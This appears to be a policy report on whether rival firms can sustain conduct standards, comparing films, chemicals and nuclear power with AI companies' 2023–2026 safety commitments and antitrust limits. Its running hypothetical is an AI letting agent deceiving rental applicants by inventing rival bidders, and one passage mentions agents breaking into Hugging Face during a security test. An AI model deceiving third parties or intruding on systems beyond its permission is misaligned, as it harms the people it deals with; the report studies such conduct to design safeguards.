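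Such records reduce the penalty needed to keep Alder and Birch honest. In case B, lying gains Alder 3 units a year if Birch is honest and 4 if it isn't. If one breach in ten is exposed and penalized, the penalty has to exceed 30 units, or three years' profit, to deter Alder while Birch is honest, and 40 units to deter it whatever Birch does. If records expose half of all breaches, the thresholds fall to 6 and 8 units. The same records would make a floor possible even in case C, where the firms have no reason of their own to want one. Lying there gains a firm 6 units a year when its rival lies too, so a penalty of just over 12 would keep it honest.

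## What held industry standards together in films, chemicals and nuclear power?

A penalty that falls only on the firm that breaks a standard can deter violations, but someone has to be able to impose it. Three American industries have had decades to work on this problem. Film studios enforced a code on sex and crime from 1934, chemical companies have run a safety and pollution programme since 1989, and nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants since about 1980. All three acted because they feared what outsiders would do to the whole industry, as did the distillers who kept whisky off television.

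### Films

In 1915 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could censor films. By 1922 New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio had censorship boards, and the studios feared that Congress would add a national one (Koppes 2012, *Show Stoppers*). The eight companies that dominated the industry hired a politician, Will Hays, to run a trade association that would keep the government out, and in 1930 they adopted the Production Code. The Code required films to punish sin and crime in the end and to uphold family, church and state.

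During the Depression, weekly film attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and RKO, Paramount, Fox and Universal went bankrupt. The studios tried to win audiences back with daring films starring Mae West and Jean Harlow. Koppes compares this to a cartel in trouble, with illicit films in place of secret price cuts. The studios also resembled the indebted airlines that started price wars.

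The way the code was enforced made it easy to undercut. A studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to a jury of executives from other studios. Each juror knew he might be the next to appeal, so juries usually sided with the studio. Repeated dealing thus sustained cooperation among the studios, but in excusing violations rather than enforcing the code.

In 1934 Catholic bishops launched the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. Maltby's chapter *The Production Code and the Hays Office* shows that Joseph Breen, who worked in the industry association's own code office, helped plan boycott threats in cities where the big companies owned many cinemas. The only large boycott was in Philadelphia and hit Warner Bros., the last studio to resist strict enforcement. Receipts there fell by 40 per cent according to press reports, while Koppes gives 15 to 20 per cent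 for neighbourhood cinemas. Hays got the discipline he wanted without having to impose it on the studio heads himself.

That July the association abolished the juries and put Breen in charge of a new office, the Production Code Administration. His staff reviewed scripts and then the finished films, and member companies agreed not to release a film without the office's certificate. A studio could still appeal, but only to the association's board in New York, which rarely overruled Breen. Because the review came before release, a studio could not profit from a breach while its rivals were still unaware of it.

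The association also set a fine of $25,000. *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a US government study, concluded that this gave the code "definite teeth". Maltby calls the fine window dressing. The association never tried to collect it, and doing so would probably have broken antitrust law. The government study also describes a much larger penalty. A film without a certificate could not play in any of the 2,800 cinemas the big companies controlled. These were about a fifth of the country's cinemas, but Koppes reports that they took in 50 to 80 per cent of the revenue.

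Suppose a film would earn 10 with its daring scenes cut and 13 with them left in. If leaving them in shuts it out of the big companies' cinemas, it would earn only between 2.6 and 6.5. Breaking the standard would then earn less from the first day, so the standard holds however little the studios care about future profits. Even the largest studios needed their rivals' screens, since Warner's cinemas were mostly in Pennsylvania, Paramount's in the Midwest and South, and those of MGM's parent company in New York and New England.

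The government study raised concerns about the same power. It reported few complaints from independent producers, but questioned whether an industry group should decide if its members' potential competitors could do business.

In 1948 the Supreme Court found that the studios had conspired to strengthen their hold on cinemas. *Auntie Em and Antitrust*, in the National Law Review, explains that the resulting decrees made the studios sell their cinemas and stop selling films in bundles. The Department of Justice reproduces the final judgment, dated February 1950. In 1952 the Court extended the protection of free speech to films, which weakened the threat of state censorship. Meanwhile television was drawing audiences away, and by the mid-1950s weekly attendance had halved. Foreign films, a minor concern when the code was written, rose from 19 per cent of the features the major companies showed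 in 1946 to 43 per cent in 1956.

In 1953 United Artists, one of the eight companies but one without a large cinema chain, released *The Moon Is Blue* after Breen's office refused it a certificate. The film was a mild comedy whose characters used words such as "virgin" and "mistress". TCM's *The Moon Is Blue* credits the controversy with making it a hit. In an advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953), a distributor claimed more than 3,300 cinemas and 8.5 million dollars in 21 weeks. RKO then showed *The French Line* without a certificate in St. Louis and set a record for the cinema, according to Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin's *The Censorship Story* (1954).

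The industry kept the code until 1968, twenty years after the ruling that had removed its main support, and then replaced it with age ratings. After the ruling, a studio that still wanted the code could enforce it through its own contracts. In late 1953, for example, the producer Hal Wallis lost his appeal over a war film, *Cease Fire*, and gave in because his contract with Paramount required a certificate, as Motion Picture Daily reported.

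Reformers had sometimes urged the studios to restrict certain films to adults, as British cinemas did, but the studios had refused because they had borrowed heavily to build cinemas for a mass audience. A rating lets parents choose for their children, so it works where the buyer wants to protect somebody. Labelling Alder's agent as one that invents rival bidders would only help landlords who want such an agent to find it.

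### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. An industry poll found that Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

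*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes the chemical industry's reputation as a commons problem. Fishermen share a stock of fish, and each can ruin it for the others by catching too many. Chemical companies share a reputation, because outsiders can't tell the careful ones from the careless ones and may punish all of them. Other industries have the same problem. In one study the paper cites, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares fell further than the recalling company's own.

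Barnett and King tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and compared them with the prices expected from the movement of the whole market. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. In the five years after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, nearly as much as the 1.4 per cent that the firm responsible for an accident lost on average between 1980 and 2000.

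In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, and made it a condition of membership. It directed companies to reduce waste but set no numerical target. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and after ten years the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

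In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme's members cleaned up. Using the government's inventory of toxic releases, they followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

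Large and well-known chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, which fits the idea that they had the most reputation to lose. But so were firms that polluted more than others in their branch. King and Lenox suggest that these firms joined for protection, since a company in trouble could point to its membership as proof that it had been careful.

Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, this result was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left after 1990, which left little change to test. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme cleaned up its members, but much weaker reason to think that it made them worse. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions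 fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members sped up their reductions while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have improved more in areas the study did not measure, including accidents.

From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compares members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) finds no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. One likely reason is that an auditor can only check what a standard requires. If the standard requires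 a plan to reduce waste, a plant with a good plan and high emissions can pass.

King had argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes need impartial checks and an outside body that can discipline members, such as a campaign group or a government threatening to regulate. Certification provided the checks but no outside body to discipline members.

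Responsible Care did help the companies, however. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one firm did almost no damage to the share prices of others. The improvement came from accidents at members' plants, which alarmed investors less than before, and it helped non-members as much as members. Barnett and King think better communication explains this. Members held thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and large firms helped small ones respond when something went wrong. Adding the time since Bhopal to the analysis explained nothing further, which is some evidence that investors had not just forgotten the accident.

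So the companies repaired their shared reputation, but no one has been able to show that they polluted less than they otherwise would have. The fishermen in the comparison can't solve their problem this way, because advertising does not restore fish stocks. King and Lenox make the same point about trade associations, which can protect their members by changing public opinion about a problem without fixing it.

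Repairing the reputation can also weaken the reason for restraint. If Alder and Birch could advertise their way out of most of the public backlash in case A, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.43 to 0.75, as in case B. A campaign that reassures the public about AI agents would therefore do little for a flat-hunter and may leave her worse off.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident lowered the share prices of electric utilities generally, and when Barnett and King wrote in 2008, regulators had still not approved a new American nuclear plant. Later in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its first chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and Joseph Rees used the image in the title of his 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

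The institute inspects its members' plants rather than relying on their own reports. Every two years or so, it sends a team of inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, to spend a week or two at each plant. They watch operators at work, examine the maintenance and interview staff, and the institute then grades the plant on a five-point scale. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know its grade.

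The chemical association also relied on embarrassment, and held many meetings where leading firms could press lagging ones. But chemical executives mostly had only what other firms reported about themselves, while nuclear executives had findings from engineers who had visited the plants.

A low grade also costs a utility money, because the mutual company that insures the plants takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The utilities own this company together, and it requires its members to belong to the institute. They have good reason to insist on these rules, because they share the bill if another utility's neglected plant is wrecked.

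The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant, backs the institute. When King and Lenox wrote, the institute had passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission twice in twenty years, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Even if this happens rarely, a utility that knows its inspectors can do it has reason to listen to them in private. The regulator also loses nothing by carrying out the punishment, unlike a firm that punishes a rival by starting a price war.

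The utilities also had little to gain by spending less on safety. For the institute's first two decades, most of them were local monopolies, and state commissions set their prices to cover approved costs. A careless utility could save on maintenance, but it could not use the saving to take customers from a careful one. If an undercutter in case A earned 10.5 instead of 13, because it saved some costs but won no customers, the critical discount factor would fall from 0.43 to 0.11, which almost any company would meet. And since an accident can destroy the reactor as well as the industry's reputation, each utility had a strong reason of its own to avoid one.

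King and Lenox report that Rees considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The effect of its inspections is hard to separate from other causes, because they began when the regulator was on high alert, in an industry with little competition. King and Lenox suspect that the regulator made the difference. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and the chemical association had no equivalent.

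### What could happen to one firm that broke the standard

| | Films | Chemicals | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 8 | 130 to 160 members, out of about 1,500 firms | A few dozen utilities |
| Who could see a breach | Code office before release, then everybody | The firm itself; auditors from 2005 | Visiting inspectors, then other chief executives |
| Cost to a firm that broke the standard alone | Most of its box office, until the studios sold their cinemas | Very little | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, possibly a shutdown |
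| What the firm stood to gain | Larger audiences | Lower costs | Lower costs, but no new customers |
| Outcome | Studios gave up the code in 1968 | Programme continues, with little sign that it cut pollution | Institute continues |

Shared fear led the firms in all three industries to agree on standards, but it did not make them comply. The film studios and nuclear utilities complied because someone other than a firm's competitors could detect a violation and take away something the firm needed. The number of firms probably mattered too, since eight studios are easier to watch than 160 chemical companies. But eight studios had failed to follow the same code between 1930 and 1934, so having few firms was not enough.

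There are only a few leading AI companies, about as many as there were studios, and they compete for customers at least as hard. But breaches of an AI standard are much harder to see. A film is the same for everyone who watches it, so Breen's staff could judge it once, before release. An AI agent's conduct varies with its instructions, so a reviewer who approves the model has not approved what it will say to a particular flat-hunter. Inspections every two years would also be too infrequent, because companies replace their models much more often than utilities replace reactors.

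AI companies also have no equivalent of the studios' cinemas. A few other businesses have somewhat similar control over access, such as cloud providers, app stores, and the property websites where letting agents advertise. Any of them could refuse AI agents that had not passed a test, and if most landlords relied on those websites, a dishonest agent would be shut out much as a film without a certificate was. But a landlord can run a downloaded model on an ordinary server and negotiate by email. The property websites would also need a reason to turn away paying landlords. The studios had a reason to refuse films without certificates because they owned the cinemas and wanted the code, but the Supreme Court objected to that ownership.

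The nuclear institute has another advantage that is even harder to copy, which is that its members have their own financial reason to be careful. A utility that neglects its plant may lose a reactor worth billions, whereas a phantom bidder costs Alder nothing unless somebody finds out. An insurer could give AI companies a similar reason if it covered them for the harm their agents do to third parties and charged more to those with poor records. But it would have claims to pay only if people like the flat-hunter could discover the lie and claim their money back.

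## How well do AI companies' shared commitments meet these conditions?

AI companies have made joint promises about safety since 2023, usually with a government present. The theory and the older industries suggest five questions about each promise: how many firms have to keep it, whether rivals can see a breach, what a firm loses by breaking it, which firms have not joined, and whether buyers would mind a breach. It also matters whom the promise protects. Most of these promises concern catastrophes, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, so a company could keep nearly all of them while its AI agents lied to people looking for a flat.

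### Promises from 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by the following summer. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, and give priority to research on bias and privacy. That research might eventually help users, such as someone looking for a flat, but the commitments did not oblige companies to treat users in any particular way. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping the commitments, and the average score was about half the available points. Some companies may have done more than they published, but their rivals could hardly check this any better than the researchers could.

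At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks setting out which severe risks they would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so one that wanted to move faster could pick lenient ones and still keep its promise, and its rivals had no common rule to hold it to.

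### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards depending on what competitors do. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that whether it adopted some measures would depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought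 the whole industry should do.

These clauses resemble the threat that kept Alder and Birch to the minimum standard, which was that each firm would follow it only until the other broke it. They can deter a breach because a rival knows in advance that its lead won't last. However, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival weakens the threat.

A company that limits its retaliation for good reasons deters its rivals less. In case B, where most of the harm stays with outsiders, Alder earns 13 if it undercuts alone and 9 if Birch matches it completely. If Birch relaxes its standard only halfway and Alder's profit falls in proportion, Alder earns 11 a year. That is more than the 10 it earned under the floor, so the threat doesn't deter it. Birch would have to give up more than three-quarters of its standard before Alder lost anything by the breach. In case A, where the public turns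 on the whole industry, a halfway response leaves Alder with 9.5 and raises the critical discount factor from 0.43 to 0.86.

The clauses can also spread one company's lapse to all the others. Suppose six companies keep a standard, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of lapsing each year, whether on purpose or by accident. If one lapse releases all the others, the chance that the standard collapses is 26 per cent within a year and 60 per cent within three. If the others relax only after two companies lapse in the same year, the yearly chance falls to about 3 per cent. But then a company that undercuts the others alone goes unpunished, even though the threat was meant to prevent such undercutting.

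A clause that lets a company relax its standard when another developer is lax does the most damage when that developer was never part of the standard. Suppose a fringe developer takes half a unit of yearly profit from each of Alder and Birch. They still earn 9.5 each under the floor, against 9 if they both drop it, and at a discount factor of 0.91 they could go on keeping it. But if their policies let them relax in response to any developer, they may drop it anyway. Each company would then lose another half a unit a year and every applicant would lose her protection, while the start-up wouldn't notice. A better clause would name the firms whose conduct can trigger a relaxation.

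The frameworks start from restraint and describe what would end it. In June 2026, Anthropic addressed a race already under way, saying it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. If each company is waiting for the others to slow down first, all of them can make this promise sincerely and keep racing. The promise becomes useful once somebody can verify that a rival has slowed down, or once one company is willing to slow down first.

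### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others, and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

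Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would shorten the detection lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But Anthropic's evaluators only give rivals information about Anthropic, which learns nothing about a rival that hasn't invited evaluators of its own. So Amodei asked governments to make the other companies match the commitment. He also warned that some of the coordination in the second step is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

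The quick endorsements that month suggested that the companies might converge. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his company would slow down. The significance of any such announcement depends on whether the firm would lose something by going back on it.

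Amodei says it would. He calls the process a race to the top, and in his November essay he describes how he thinks it works in hiring. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in it. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and journalists.

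Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that loses several of them over a safety practice is harmed within one hiring season. Unlike a price war, this punishment costs the other companies nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to seem a good fit, so they may cite the practice whether or not it swayed them. He also thinks the standard at Anthropic's "top" is far too low, and that the company speeds up the race for everyone while it improves safety.

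Relying on recruits to uphold a conduct floor is difficult because they can see only some of what a company does. A candidate can find out whether a company has embedded evaluators, but she is unlikely to know how its AI letting agent talks to rental applicants.

### The planned standards authority

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. News reports up to early December did not mention a launch.

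*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, gives the fullest account of what the AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would do. The body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made, which would help because each company chose its own risk thresholds after the Seoul summit. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that already does some testing.

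The new body is modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel a firm. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong, and a government agency oversees FINRA's work. FINRA therefore controls something its members need, as the film studios did when they owned the cinemas. An AI developer could leave a purely private authority and keep selling. Stan notes that nobody has specified the new body's enforcement powers.

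The three companies had wanted a body with federal backing. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Li adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Three firms that discuss a standard openly should be few enough to keep it, but the developers outside the agreement are a difficulty. Li reports that the working group expects the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of downloadable models, though the standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. Membership rules were undecided. Leaving those developers out would matter less for a standard on dangers that only the newest models pose than for a rule about phantom bidders.

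Some people in the industry have the opposite worry, that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that makers of downloadable models will have little say in its rules. An earlier government scheme gave them some grounds for concern. In August the White House discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others how it would vet new models before release, but it had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this. If a standard is secret, companies that aren't allowed to read it can't follow it, and their customers can't check whether they do.

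### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump called "morally binding". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its four layers of control:

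1. Internal controls that track a model's abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether it meets safety requirements, and can stop it from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team to run those controls.
3. An external auditor to verify that they work.
4. An independent board committee to oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and see that problems get fixed.

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. The auditors' findings have no deadline.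 Stan calls the pledges voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one, so the two accounts differ little in practice.

The deadlines make part of the accord easy to check, because rivals will know within days of New Year whether a company has named an auditor. The audit's findings are harder for them to check. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, so the audit helps the company discover its failings sooner, but rivals learn only what the company publishes. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies, so an auditor known for failing clients may get fewer of them. The standards authority's plan to certify auditors could help if the authority is willing to revoke an auditor's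 certification.

Six firms are probably too many to keep a costly standard without talking. But the accord provides for regular meetings on standards and best practices, and talking made a large difference in Fonseca and Normann's experiment. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The accord has no penalty, so any deterrence has to come from outside it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a vague reference to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for something stricter. Fear of legislation kept American whisky off television for decades, so even a vague threat may deter companies. Gan's model, however, implies that the accord would not slow the race.

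The signatories suggest why the accord's terms are so light. Days before signing it, Zuckerberg and Huang had been among the reasons a public regulator was making no progress. The accord's terms, like the American brewers' prices, probably went only as far as the most reluctant member would accept. Several signatories already had much of what it asks for.

A harsher alternative has reached Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability could cover an agent that invented a bidder without instructions, a case no joint commitment covers. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

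### Whom do the commitments protect?

The accord does protect some third parties. In a security test earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Hugging Face had not made the agents and was not their customer in that encounter. Controls that stop a model from attacking other people's computers would have helped it, and would help others in its position.

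Of the companies' shared promises, the Dumfries House Principles come closest to covering the flat-hunter's case. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed them in December, after two months of talks that began at a meeting with King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the ten principles. LaCasse reports that they include fairness, human dignity, and models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but finds it unclear how binding they are. An agent that invents a bidder is not honest by design, but the company could reply that it designed the model to be honest and that the landlord's instructions caused the lie. The principles don't name anyone to settle that dispute.

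| | Seoul commitments | Standards authority, as planned | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 16 at first | 3 founders | 6 | At least 5 |
| Who could see a breach | Mostly the company itself | Certified auditors and testers | The company's auditor and board | Nobody in particular |
| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity | Undecided | Bad publicity, perhaps a stricter law | Bad publicity |
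| Outside it | Most Chinese developers | Meta and many makers of downloadable models, at first | Amazon, Microsoft, Chinese developers | Unclear |
| Would buyers want a breach? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Some would |
| Protects against | Catastrophe | Mainly catastrophe and security failures | Catastrophe and cyberattacks | Unfair or dishonest treatment, in general terms |

The row about buyers helps to explain the one below it. Hardly any customer wants a model that escapes from its test environment or explains how to make a pathogen, so a company loses few sales by keeping the safeguards against these. It is tempted to drop them to release models faster, since testing takes time. Business customers may even ask for proof that a product is safe. Deutscher mentions an AI audit standard that a start-up, AIUC, wrote with input from more than 250 executives at large American companies. Such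 buyers mainly want to know that an agent won't embarrass or steal from their own company. A rule about how the agent treats the people it deals with on the customer's behalf can cost the customer money, and AI companies have so far promised least where their customers would have most reason to object.

### A line held against a large buyer

In early 2026 Anthropic kept two restrictions that a very large customer, the US Defense Department, wanted removed. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department had awarded contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February.

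Amodei refused in a public statement the day before. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because the government may buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also said that current models were not reliable enough to choose and fire on targets by themselves. People under surveillance are clearly third parties, so the surveillance restriction was a conduct standard of the kind this report examines, though only one company held it in that form.

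On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

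OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that the contract and its technical controls also excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman had said that he shared Anthropic's limits, and asked the department to offer the same terms to every company. Whether OpenAI undercut Anthropic therefore depends on how far its safeguards restrict uses that the law permits. As with the web fetchers that ignore robots.txt, one company could call the same conduct a breach and another call it compliance.

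The five tests give mixed results. There were only four suppliers, and the dispute was so public that every rival knew Anthropic's position and the deadline. But the buyer punished the company that kept the standard. In the letting agents example, Birch loses some landlords when it alone is honest, whereas here a single customer could also turn other customers away.

Other buyers pushed back. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States that weekend, and many people deleted ChatGPT. Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. So one company's refusal raised a competitor's standard, at least on paper, by a route close to the one Amodei describes. It worked because newspapers covered the quarrel and the public could imagine being watched. When an applicant pays an extra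 100 a month, newspapers don't cover it and the public can't easily imagine the harm.

Joint refusal would have been stronger, but a large buyer needs only one willing seller. If each of four suppliers independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the department would still find at least one willing supplier 59 per cent of the time. The suppliers could lower that chance by promising one another to refuse, but competition authorities might investigate such an agreement.

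## May rival firms lawfully agree on a floor?

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output, as illegal "per se", meaning that no justification can save them. They judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it case by case. Buyers who lose money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss.

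### Restraint without an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements. The two petrol stations that keep prices up by watching each other's signs break no American law, although motorists may pay as much as they would under a cartel. In 1954 the Supreme Court heard a case in which film distributors had all refused to supply new films to a cinema in suburban Baltimore. It held that matching behaviour does not by itself prove a conspiracy. In 2007, in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, it added that a lawsuit cannot go ahead unless the plaintiff alleges facts that point to an agreement. Alder and Birch can therefore each lawfully forbid phantom bidders while privately intending to drop the rule if the other does.

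A court can infer an agreement from how rivals respond to an open invitation. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight at the top of each letter, and asked them to make cheaper cinemas raise their ticket prices. The distributors largely went along, and in 1939 the Supreme Court inferred an agreement without proof that they had spoken to one another. An invitation that nobody accepts doesn't break Section 1, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge it under its own statute. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to tell its only rival how their price war could end.

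AI companies have made similar-sounding offers, including Anthropic's conditional promise to slow down and the big labs' quick endorsements of a slower pace in September. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a suit that month alleging that the companies agreed to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need more than four similar announcements to prove an agreement. The companies can also reply that they were addressing governments, because the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together since 1961, even for laws that hurt their rivals.

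### Why a pact that works is easy to prove

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers examine new models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

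If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement among the labs, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product. If the labs sign with one another, a court could treat the pause as a limit on output and condemn it outright.

A pause works through commitment, notice, verification and consequences for a lab that defects. Felstead points out that these features also prove that competitors have an agreement and what its terms are. Alder and Birch need much the same things to hold a floor, and if they arrange them together, they leave evidence such as a rulebook, audit reports and perhaps the minutes of the meeting that set the penalty. A tacit floor leaves no such evidence, but it is the easiest kind for hidden conduct to undermine.

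| How Alder and Birch could ban phantom bidders | American law | What would hold the ban up |
|---|---|---|
| Each adopts the ban alone | Lawful | Fear that the other would retaliate |
| Each hires the same auditor under a separate contract | Defensible, but open to challenge | The auditor's findings |
| They sign an agreement with penalties | Courts weigh it or condemn it outright | The penalties |
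| They ask together for a law | Lawful lobbying | Nothing until the law passes |
| A law requires the ban | Obeying it is not a conspiracy | The state |

Felstead's example, a pause, is the hardest case because it directly reduces what the labs develop and sell. A ban on phantom bidders leaves Alder and Birch free to sell as many agents as they like at any price, so a court would more likely weigh its effects than condemn it outright. But the ban would stop them from competing on something that some landlords, who are the buyers, value.

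The choice of penalty matters too. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The guild argued that copying was wrongful, but in 1941 the Supreme Court held that this would not justify a boycott by competitors. If Alder and Birch persuaded property websites to shut out Cedar for lying to applicants, they would face the same objection, even if the lies were illegal.

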